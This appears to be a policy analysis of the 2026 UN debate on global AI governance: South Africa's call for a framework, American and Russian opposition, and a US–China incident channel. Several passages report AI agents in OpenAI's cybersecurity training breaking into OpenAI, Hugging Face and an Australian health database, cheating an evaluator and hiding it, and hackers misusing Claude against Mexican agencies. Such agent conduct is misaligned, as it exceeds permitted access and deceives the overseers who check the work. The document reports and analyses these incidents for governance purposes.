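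A funded testing centre in Nairobi or Dhaka could test a local start-up's model for free and cover most of the cost that would have put the company out of business. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits, and such a hub could perhaps support these centres.

Medicine offers some evidence that common standards can even help latecomers. Since 2001 the World Health Organization has checked the quality of medicines that UN agencies and poorer countries buy. Indian manufacturers make a large share of the medicines on its approved list. The standard was demanding, but meeting it helped them sell abroad because buyers had evidence of their quality. A common AI test could do the same for an Indian or Nigerian developer if foreign regulators accepted the result, for example if EU regulators recognized a test done in Kenya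 instead of repeating it.

Testing centres would not fully address Pakistan's and Malaysia's complaints, which were also about who decides. Staff at a well-equipped laboratory in Dhaka could still be applying thresholds that American and Chinese officials had chosen. Developing countries would therefore need seats on whatever body sets the thresholds, and those would cost much less than a laboratory. The centres would also need steady funding. Until the money arrives, poorer countries have good reason to resist broad duties on everyone, but much less reason to resist duties that fall on a handful of frontier developers.

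### Where South Africa fits

South Africa has much in common with these governments. Lamola wanted Africa to have a say in shaping the rules, and he linked AI to minerals much as Suminwa did. Ramaphosa wanted developing countries to have their own AI capacity, a goal Rahman or Jaishankar could easily have endorsed.

South Africa differs from these governments on control. Ramaphosa wanted government authority over AI companies, and he signed the Call for Control, which Nigeria, India and Pakistan had not signed when it launched. Lamola of South Africa and Shettima of Nigeria both addressed the Assembly on 24 September. They represented two of Africa's largest economies and gave other delegations rather different ideas of what Africa wanted. South Africa could probably unite most of the continent's 54 votes behind money and participation, but it would find it harder to unite them behind licences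 or a power to stop an AI release.

A strict right of national choice can protect a poor country from a powerful one, but it would also be hard to reconcile with Ramaphosa's own list of dangers, which included mass surveillance. Governments often carry out such surveillance themselves. If each state alone decides which uses of AI fit its national goals, a government that tracks its critics with AI can reject foreign scrutiny on its citizens' behalf as interference.

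Nkosi's request avoided most of these disagreements by leaving the framework's contents open. China, India and Nigeria might all accept a promise to develop a framework, then disagree over Ramaphosa's five elements once drafting began. South Africa's demand that investment accompany the safeguards is probably its best answer to these governments, but a resolution would have to include the funding as well as the duties to make it convincing. Norway, Germany and other rich signatories of the Call for Control could afford testing centres in Lagos and Dhaka, but they would probably want to know first that Nigeria and Bangladesh would accept the tests.

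## Governments that reject global AI governance

Nkosi left the framework's contents open, which might help governments that disagree about them to support the same resolution, but doesn't address the objections of a government that opposes any global framework. On 22 September, the day SAnews published his interview, President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme" that the United States "totally rejects" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

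### What the Americans told the UN

Trump wanted existing law enforcement to deal with any trouble AI caused. "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice," he said, according to *Trump says US Justice Department could rein in AI companies if needed* (Rozen and Slattery, 2026). He also said his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He conceded that "we have to be careful", but his policy was to "encourage it, not rein it in", Global Times reports.

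Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more diplomatic in the Security Council the next day. He said worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted America's allies and partners to share in its benefits.

The United States had publicly rejected global AI governance before South Africa made its request. Kratsios told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account. In February 2026 he said in New Delhi that "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

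Kratsios warned against letting international dialogue drift toward global governance, which implies that he could accept dialogue without a move toward governance. An American delegation might attend a UN meeting on AI safety and still vote against a resolution promising a framework.

Russia's position overlaps with the American one. 谭 reports that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue must be among governments and based on consensus. A consensus rule would let Russia or the United States block any framework it opposed. Russia did not insist on consensus in 2019, when it won the cybercrime mandate in a divided vote.

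In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, President Javier Milei of Argentina criticised the UN for imposing policies from above and so threatening economic development and sovereignty, according to C-Fam, an American campaign group. His criticism was not specifically about AI, but a year earlier his government had refused to support the Pact for the Future, whose annex promised the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. His government has also tried to attract AI companies by promising light regulation.

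### Growth, and the case against regulating in advance

Trump said that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". If he is even partly right, delaying it would be expensive. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so if AI raised output by 1%, a rule that delayed that gain by a year would cost around $300 billion. Most people would never notice the loss, because nobody can identify the factories that would have opened or the drugs that would have been discovered.

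Supporters of a framework can accept the arithmetic and still want tests, since a few weeks of testing for a handful of models is much less than a year's delay for all of AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that countries would get AI's full benefits only once regulation was in place. An accident could also reduce growth more than the rules would. American utilities largely stopped ordering nuclear reactors around the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. High costs were a major reason, but public fear also contributed.

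A free-market government like Milei's can also argue that regulators don't know enough to write good rules in advance. In 2019, few officials would have guessed that AI's first big effect on schools would be essays written by chatbots. Rules based on their guesses might have restricted harmless products and missed the real problems. On this view, governments should let companies experiment, and should punish fraud, theft or negligence when it happens. Trump's plan to watch AI through the Justice Department relies on much the same idea.

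Court-ordered compensation works well for limited harms that somebody can pay for, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad tax advice. It works badly for a pandemic, which no court could undo and no company could pay for.

Prosecutors would also struggle with AI that acts on its own. The main American hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it was far from clear that any person had intended it. Governments that wait for a crime before acting may therefore find no one to prosecute for some of the most worrying incidents.

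Trump also argued that the warnings came from people with a bad record, saying that AI's critics were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. The planet has continued to warm, so climate change is a poor example for his case, though it is fair to ask how earlier predictions turned out. The critics are also not the same people. Roytburg (2026) notes in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all need, thought the fears overblown.

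### Sovereignty and the UN's record

The sovereignty objection is that Americans should decide American AI policy through the government they elect. This is a weak legal argument against Nkosi's request, because an Assembly resolution would not bind the United States, and neither would a treaty it declined to join.

The argument is better as a political one. If the Assembly voted to adopt safety standards over American objections, the European Union could cite them when it fined an American company, and courts or investors might come to treat them as normal good practice. The United States would then feel pressure to follow rules it had never accepted.

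But the present arrangement also puts pressure on other countries. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, and Australians did not vote for the American officials who decide how closely to supervise OpenAI. A duty to warn the affected country would protect Australia's sovereignty and limit America's very little.

Kratsios also doubted that international bodies could govern AI effectively. In New Delhi he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". The slow progress of the UN's cybercrime convention gives him some support. Many UN members also jail their critics, and they might use a negotiation about dangerous AI to seek rules on what chatbots may tell people about their governments. The Trump administration acted on its distrust in January 2026, when it announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations,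 including the UN climate convention, which Singapore's foreign minister later cited as a model for AI.

Separate national rules also create bureaucracy, however, because an American company that sells in sixty countries could face sixty sets of tests and forms. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue would help reduce such fragmentation, according to a United Nations transcript. Americans also rely on the technical work of some UN agencies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel and which the United States helped to found.

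### Who would hold the power?

A person who distrusts governments has good reason to fear a world authority for AI. If one body licensed every powerful model, whoever controlled it could favour certain companies or demand access to everyone's data. Voters could not remove its leaders, and a developer who disagreed with a decision could not escape it by moving to another country. This is probably the best objection to the most far-reaching proposals for an international institution. It is much weaker against a body that tests models and publishes the results, and has hardly any force against an agreement to report accidents.

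Rejecting a global body also leaves power concentrated where it is now. Amodei and Altman both asked the Council to make sure that AI's power did not end up in one company or country. Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies in a social media post that singled out Amodei. Roytburg writes that the Trump administration has used such power by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalling the release of one of its models. This use of national power should also concern anyone worried about state control of AI.

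The last objection concerns rivals, because Trump, according to Kovac, thought that whoever masters AI first wins. If so, a rule that American companies obey and Chinese companies secretly break would be worse for the United States than no rule. Only strict verification could prevent secret violations, and AI models are hard to inspect.

Guterres replied that Cold War rivals had also recognised the need to manage a shared existential risk, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*). The United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their missiles while still competing for an advantage because each had satellites to count the other's launchers, but satellites cannot count AI models. The comparison therefore supports starting with measures that need little verification, such as warning each other about accidents.

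Winning the AI race gives a country no advantage if it can't control the system it builds. Altman told the Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI." Trump can answer that he doesn't believe in this danger, but then the argument is about the evidence for it and no longer about China.

### What Washington will accept

Four days after Trump's speech, his government announced an AI agreement with China. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, following a three-day summit in Washington between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Both governments issued statements on 26 September and planned a separate dialogue for November on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called this the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident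 channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new name for the technology.

An emergency channel between Beijing and Washington could prevent a disaster. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and began shutting down pumps at an American water plant. Officials in Washington might take it for a military attack and prepare to retaliate. Chinese officials could call to explain what had happened and perhaps tell American engineers how to stop the agent. The two governments would need to have agreed beforehand on who makes the call and who answers it, because working that out during the emergency would delay the call.

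Many of the channel's details are unclear. Wu describes China's one-page statement as light on details, and the reports of the agreement do not define an incident or mention a deadline for reporting one, a duty on companies to tell their own government, or any testing. A government could stay silent about an embarrassing accident and say it was not serious enough to report. The channel helps after something has gone wrong, but by itself it would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

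The channel also excludes all other countries. Guterres had asked the countries leading in AI to share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The two leading countries then agreed to share some of it with each other. If an American AI agent damaged a bank in Johannesburg, South Africa would have no right to use the channel or to see the information shared through it.

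Still, the agreement weakens the claim that rivalry makes cooperation on AI impossible. Washington promised to communicate with its main competitor about AI accidents. It evidently objects less to international cooperation than to giving an international body a say over American companies. China is more flexible, since it does not oppose international oversight within the UN (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

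### How the United States has voted

The American position in the Assembly has changed completely since 2024. Under President Joe Biden, the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024 and co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building in July. That December, Britain's deputy ambassador praised American leadership on AI governance, citing the March resolution as an example (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*).

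After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Assembly still established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote that August. Later that year the United States voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, although it had supported the previous year's version. In February 2026 it opposed the appointment of the Panel's forty members, and its delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2.

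Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the scientific panel's appointments in February. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 states did not vote. Argentina did not vote against the appointments, so even a government that dislikes UN policymaking may not think a panel of scientists is worth opposing. The 117 votes in favor exceeded the 80 that a two-thirds rule would have required. But approving a list of experts was a much smaller step than committing to a framework, and some of the 117 governments would probably hesitate to promise one whose contents they could not predict.

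### What American opposition would do to a resolution

The United States cannot veto an Assembly resolution, but it can force a vote. South Africa and its partners might well win, though American diplomats could continue to cite their opposition to the text for years.

A more serious problem would be carrying out the framework after the vote. If a UN office had to investigate incidents like the one in Australia, it would need OpenAI's records of what the agent did and what instructions it had. The company could refuse to hand them over unless American law required it to, whereas American prosecutors could go to court for them. The United States also has the largest assessed share of the UN's regular budget, at 22%, and has often paid late, so an expensive new office might be unable to hire its staff.

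American opposition might end before the negotiations do. If talks began in 2027 and moved at the pace of the cybercrime convention, they would end in 2032, three years after Trump leaves office. US policy changed in 2025 after one election, and another could reverse it. Joining a treaty would be harder, because the Constitution requires approval by two-thirds of the Senate. A future president who wanted common tests or incident reports could still arrange much of this through existing agencies, and would find it easier to join talks already under way than to start them.

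South Africa's poor relations with Washington probably matter less than they seem to, because Trump objects to global AI governance whoever sponsors it. The United States did not sign Finland and Norway's appeal either. In February 2025 Trump ordered a halt to American aid to South Africa, partly because of its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. This quarrel might have more effect on other governments. A government negotiating a trade deal with Trump could find it safer to co-sponsor an AI resolution from Singapore than the same one from South Africa.

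The sponsors could also try to avoid a vote by removing whatever the United States disliked. Trump would find it hard to oppose a resolution that encouraged governments to tell one another about serious AI accidents, since he had just agreed to do this with China. Such a resolution might be quite useful to a country like South Africa, which is outside that arrangement. But it would not commit anyone to developing a global framework, so Nkosi would have to decide whether he wanted that commitment enough to accept an American vote against it.

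## What the General Assembly had produced by December 2026

By early December 2026, news reports had covered only one text on AI moving through the General Assembly's 81st session. Russia wrote it, and a committee approved it over American and European objections. No report of its contents mentions a promise to develop a global framework.

As far as published reports show, by December 2026 the General Assembly had not adopted a text on AI, committed states to developing a global framework, or given anyone the job of drafting one by a certain date. Nkosi's request required an adopted text containing that commitment. He didn't ask for a drafting body or a deadline, but without them governments could easily let the commitment lapse.

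### What the speeches added up to

When the general debate closed, Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said that 128 of the 194 delegations had raised AI, more than had spoken on climate change and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). (There were more delegations than UN members because observers such as the European Union also speak.) In November, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said 135 leaders had raised AI, up from three in 2017, Global Issues reports. His count covered the whole high-level week, including many other meetings, which may explain the higher number.

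Two-thirds of the speakers mentioned AI, which is good evidence that governments now care about it but almost no evidence of what they would sign. These 128 speakers include Trump, who rejected international control, and Nigeria's vice president, who refused to give in to "paranoia". The figure also counts a minister who named AI once in a list of the world's problems the same as a president who spent five minutes on it.

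At the opening, Rahman warned against letting "an arms race for control of AI" carry the world over the precipice, Molobela reports. He also said that governments could not deal with AI alone because they no longer had a monopoly on expertise, capital or technology. At the close, he called for AI governance that was inclusive and "attentive to the needs of developing countries", which was consistent with Lamola's position. He is not reported to have called on the Assembly to adopt anything in either speech.

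### The Security Council's meeting

The Security Council also took up AI in September, when France held its presidency. On the 23rd, France's foreign minister chaired a briefing on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use for harm as well as for good.

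Ministers and the heads of AI companies spoke, but no resolution is known to have followed.

Nkosi asked for a promise by the international community, and even a Security Council resolution would not have been one. The Council has fifteen members, which in 2026 did not include South Africa, and they cannot make promises on behalf of the other 178 UN member states.

The Security Council's members can, however, bind the other states. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council required every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution on AI could bind all states at once without ratification, which an Assembly resolution cannot do. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, and the United States and Russia both object to international control of AI. South Africa would also have reason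 to be wary, since Lamola complained to the Assembly the next day that Africa had no permanent seat on the Council.

### Russia's draft resolution

The Assembly's Second Committee approved Russia's draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, and other Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

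Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft resolution on AI governance, according to Stepunin (2026) in *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ*, a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper. In the draft's thirteen paragraphs, states would confirm the UN's role as a place to discuss non-military AI and stress the need to protect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life.

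*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, gives a fuller account of the Russian draft resolution. The draft was meant to have governments take stock of the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and confirm their support for both. It also covers technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, the digital divide and "digital sovereignty", meaning a country's control over its own digital systems.

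A government could vote for all of this without changing anything it does. None of the accounts mentions a deadline, a drafting committee or a promise to develop a framework. The two bodies can also continue without the draft. The Panel's forty members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, have terms until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

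The Assembly had not yet adopted the draft, which it was due to consider in plenary later in December. If it adopts the draft, the 81st session will have a resolution on AI, but not the promise Nkosi asked for.

### Why 57 states voted against a mild text

The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in 2025, so a text supporting them might have passed the same way. Instead, 57 states voted against the text on AI. Votes had become routine in the Second Committee, which took recorded votes on twelve of the thirteen texts it approved, but only three states voted against one of these, a text on sand and dust storms. The American delegation opposed that text because it referred to meetings held in Tehran.

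Most of the objections EconoTimes reports were procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before states had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured some technologies over others, probably meaning open-source models. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said critics had complained about the attention the draft gave to open-source technology.

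Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most disputed passages during the talks and had not wanted to split the consensus on AI. He thought some opponents disliked prioritising help for developing countries, or expressing concern that a few companies and states controlled the technology. He may be right about some of them, but Zambia, which stood to gain from such help, abstained, complaining that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

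The sponsors probably mattered too. Many European governments would hesitate to support any text from Russia, Belarus and North Korea while Russia was at war with Ukraine. A similar draft from South Africa and Norway might have done better, although the procedural objections would have remained.

Russia's cybercrime mandate also won 79 votes in 2019, against 60, and it started a treaty negotiation. The AI draft, which won the same number of votes seven years later, expressed support for two existing bodies. It won 58% of the yes and no votes, so it too would have failed if it had needed two-thirds.

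The European objection matters most for South Africa. A draft committing states to develop a framework would have influenced the UN's later talks on digital policy more strongly than Russia's draft did, so the European Union could have told South Africa to wait for those talks. South Africa could have replied that it wanted only a promise to start work, and that the talks were a good place to decide what the work should cover.

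### How South Africa voted

None of the four accounts of the vote gives South Africa's position. It was not among the four co-sponsors that Stepunin names.

The vote would have been awkward for South Africa. Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran, all fellow members of BRICS, voted in favour. The draft contained much of what Lamola and Ramaphosa had asked for on behalf of developing countries, including technology transfer and stronger national capacity. On the other hand, Norway, which had launched the Call for Control with Finland, voted against. The draft's reported contents also include nothing on testing models, reporting incidents or keeping AI under human control, the parts of Ramaphosa's plan that dealt with danger.

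South Africa seems more likely to have voted yes than no, given its record of backing BRICS texts on AI under the UN. The committee's roll call would show how it voted. But even a yes vote would have been for support and assistance, so it would not show that South Africa was pursuing the commitment Nkosi had described.

### Texts from the other committees

Texts on AI in weapons go through the First Committee. At the previous session the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported. It also demanded, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, that "human control and oversight" remain over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Four nuclear-armed states, Britain, France, Russia and the United States, voted against it.

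These resolutions are from the 80th session, so they don't count as a response to Nkosi. But the one on military AI left work for the 81st. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly used it to schedule informal exchanges between states in Geneva and request a factual summary for the First Committee in autumn 2026. The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

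That summary gave states an obvious occasion for a new resolution on military AI. One web search and one news search found no First Committee text on AI from the 81st session, but one may exist. The committee approves dozens of drafts each autumn that no newspaper mentions, and the plenary may have adopted one on AI in the first days of December. But a text on military AI would not cover civilian models, so it could meet only part of Nkosi's request.

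The searches did not cover the Third Committee or drafts that sponsors took straight to the plenary. A Third Committee text on privacy or children's rights could easily mention AI without anybody calling it an AI resolution. A plenary resolution could in principle be exactly what Nkosi wanted. However, the reporters who covered Russia's much weaker draft would probably have noticed if 193 states had promised to develop a global framework for AI.

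### The campaign South Africa did run

South Africa's campaign for an International Panel on Inequality shows how it seeks action from the Assembly. During its G20 presidency in 2025, it commissioned a report on global inequality, which recommended a permanent international body to monitor the problem. South Africa, Brazil, Norway and Spain held an event on 23 September to win support for an Assembly resolution, SAnews reports. The next day, Lamola asked the Assembly on behalf of all four countries to "throw its weight behind" the idea.

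South Africa is not known to have had a partner, an event or a planned resolution for its AI request. Its big event in New York, held the day the Security Council discussed losing control of AI, was about inequality.

The Call for Control, which South Africa had signed, did have partners and a launch, but Finland and Norway organised that campaign.

The difference comes partly from the subjects themselves. The inequality panel would assess evidence and advise governments, much as the Scientific Panel already does for AI, so South Africa was asking the Assembly to do for inequality roughly what it had done for AI in August 2025. A promise to go further on AI would be harder to win, because governments would reasonably ask what came next. South Africa had also spent a year or more preparing the inequality plan, but had been alarmed about AI for only weeks.

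It isn't clear whether the four countries had submitted their resolution on inequality by December, so the better-organised campaign may not have succeeded yet either. But governments that liked the inequality panel knew which embassies to call and what they would be voting for, while those that liked Nkosi's idea about AI had only an interview to work from.

### What came out of the first Global Dialogue

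A government seeking support for a framework might also turn to the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital diplomacy. The co-chairs were El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, and Estonia's, Rein Tammsaar, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*.

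López and Tammsaar saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One was that AI holds real promise for development if people weigh its risks and countries build capacity rather than just get access. Another was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. South Africa could quote both to support the investment Ramaphosa wanted.

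CADE's list of recurring themes includes international cooperation on AI governance, human rights and the protection of children, but not an agreement to develop a common framework. The Assembly set up the Dialogue for discussion, so such an agreement would have been surprising.

The summary does not bind any state, but a sponsor can try to put its wording into a resolution, where states would have to accept or reject it. Russia seems to have tried this, since Chumakov said that critics had accused Russia of quoting the summary selectively.

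### The next chances to make the commitment

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October Rahman appointed two UN ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, to chair it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The second pair of co-chairs of the Global Dialogue has a more promising task than the first. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Assembly decided when it created the Dialogue that this pair would consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". The results will feed into a high-level review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. South Africa could propose that one of these common understandings be a promise to develop a framework.

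An earlier draft of the 2025 resolution would have had governments negotiate a declaration on their common understandings, but states weakened the final version to require only consultations. Negotiators must agree on the wording of a text that states can adopt, whereas consultations can end with co-chairs describing what they heard. South Africa would therefore need to persuade governments in 2027 to accept something close to what they removed in 2025.

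In the Compact, leaders scheduled its review for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, although Brookings says the review will coincide with the May Dialogue. A promise made at the review would come a session later than Nkosi wanted. Jahangir and Hendrix note that Switzerland will also host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, but that is not a meeting of the Assembly.

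| When | Occasion | Could it produce the commitment Nkosi wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The plenary considers the Second Committee's drafts | Yes, if a state won an amendment adding the promise |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Not by itself, but the consultations could supply the wording |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | No, since a declaration there would commit only the governments that backed it |
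| Until September 2027 | Rest of the 81st session | Yes, through a new draft resolution |
| From September 2027 | Review of the Global Digital Compact | Yes, but a session late |

An amendment in December would be the quickest route but probably a bad one, because it would attach the promise to a Russian text that the European Union, Canada, Australia and Norway had just opposed. They are among those most likely to want a framework. A separate draft after the May Dialogue looks better. By then the consultations might have produced wording that many states could accept, and the European Union could no longer object that nobody had discussed the substance. South Africa would have about four months left in the session to find co-sponsors and bring the draft to a vote.

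## The questions that divide the positions

If South Africa brought the General Assembly a draft that defined every term, governments could no longer talk past one another about whether a "framework" means a treaty or a list of good practices. They would still disagree about whether rules can work without American support, how soon AI could do serious harm abroad, who would lose from safety rules, and whether 193 states can write useful rules. There is some evidence on each question, though much of it comes from other fields, such as landmines and shipping.

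### Can rules work without the leading AI powers?

South Africa has twice helped write an arms treaty that the most powerful countries refused to join. In September 1997 one of its diplomats, Jacob Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference where states agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. American forces hardly used such mines after 1991, although the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

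The landmine ban has since weakened. Russia mined large parts of Ukraine after its invasion in 2022, and by February 2026 five countries that border Russia had left the treaty because they wanted mines for their defence. Finland, one of the five, launched the Call for Control with Norway seven months later.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has achieved much less. South Africa was among the countries that led the push for it. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to open negotiations, and delegates had a text by the following July. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none is known to have given up a warhead because of the treaty.

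The treaty banning landmines saved many lives through its members' own restraint, because dozens of countries had the weapons. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a promise by the others to do without them changed little. Frontier AI is closer to the nuclear case, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. This is good evidence for the view that an AI treaty without Washington would be mostly symbolic. China may be easier to bring in, because it says it accepts international oversight within the UN.

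But AI companies need foreign customers, whereas a state can keep a nuclear arsenal without any. Countries that adopt AI rules could therefore enforce them on companies from countries that don't, as already happens in shipping. Ports inspect foreign ships and can detain unsafe ones, and the main shipping conventions require members to hold ships from non-member states to the same standards. A tanker registered in a country that ignores the rules must still meet them to unload in Rotterdam.

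The European Union already has some power of this kind over AI. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, although the Trump administration disliked European technology rules. Meta refused. American developers will evidently accept some foreign rules that their own government opposes if the market is large enough.

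Small markets have much less power. Companies that face too many different local requirements may leave smaller countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Some governments have also signed digital trade agreements that limit their right to demand a company's source code, which could hinder inspections.

Market access also gives regulators little leverage over a company that can do without their market. The World Bank praises a joint investigation by the Australian and British privacy regulators into Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from 10 billion facial images. European regulators fined the company too, but they have had trouble collecting the money.

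A more serious problem is that a model can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still training and testing them, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. Governments would have to make safety inside the laboratory a condition of sale. The United States does this with medicines. Its inspectors visit Indian drug factories, and the manufacturers let them in because they want American customers.

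The best test would be for the European Union and several other large markets to demand independent checks of the models that developers use internally. If American companies agreed, the result would favour the position of Türkiye, Singapore and the signatories of the Call for Control, who could then start without the United States. If the companies kept their best models out of those markets, or the United States forced the European Union to back down by threatening tariffs, the result would favour starting with voluntary measures that the United States could accept.

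### Is the danger urgent and international?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York. It covers the incident that many of them had in mind. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests compromised parts of the company's own systems and parts of Hugging Face's. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

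The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to this: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three came together in a real system that summer. But the Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one was. The incident is strong evidence that agents can do harm nobody asked for, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe.

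Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) think the Panel misread the episode. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the system did what its developer had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few limits, they say, harmful shortcuts are predictable. They would hold the company liable rather than treat the episode as a technical mystery. They also object to language that attributes motives to the agents, such as the Panel's statement that agents "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group.

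Tucker and his colleagues are right that a company remains responsible for what its agents do. The Panel partly agrees, saying the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. But a company being at fault doesn't make the danger ordinary. A virus that escapes from a careless laboratory still spreads, even though the laboratory is at fault. The two sides mainly disagree about whether good security would be enough for more capable agents, which cannot be determined from one incident.

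The Hugging Face break-in is also limited evidence of an international danger, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States and American courts could deal with most of it. The break-in at the Australian health database is stronger evidence because it crossed a border. The Center on International Cooperation lists breaches of government systems among the events behind the Security Council's September meeting.

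Criminals' use of AI has given governments further reason to worry. In December 2025 hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, the World Bank reports. In 2026 researchers at Amazon found that hackers using widely available AI tools had breached 600 firewalls across dozens of countries. These cases cross borders, and they are serious whether or not AI could escape human control. But police forces already cooperate against hackers, so the cases support improving that cooperation more than creating a new institution.

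The Panel has a better argument for international rules, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. An agent might misbehave once in Canada, once in Kenya and once in Japan, and each government might treat its own incident as a local fault. Even the United States would learn from shared reports.

The urgency is harder to judge. In its preliminary report in July, the Panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but one could say the same of almost any new technology. It more easily justifies inexpensive steps that governments can reverse, such as incident reports and tests, than a treaty meant to last for decades. Bengio leads the other major scientific assessment, Bengio, Ravindran and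 colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so although more than 100 experts contributed to it, the two assessments are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

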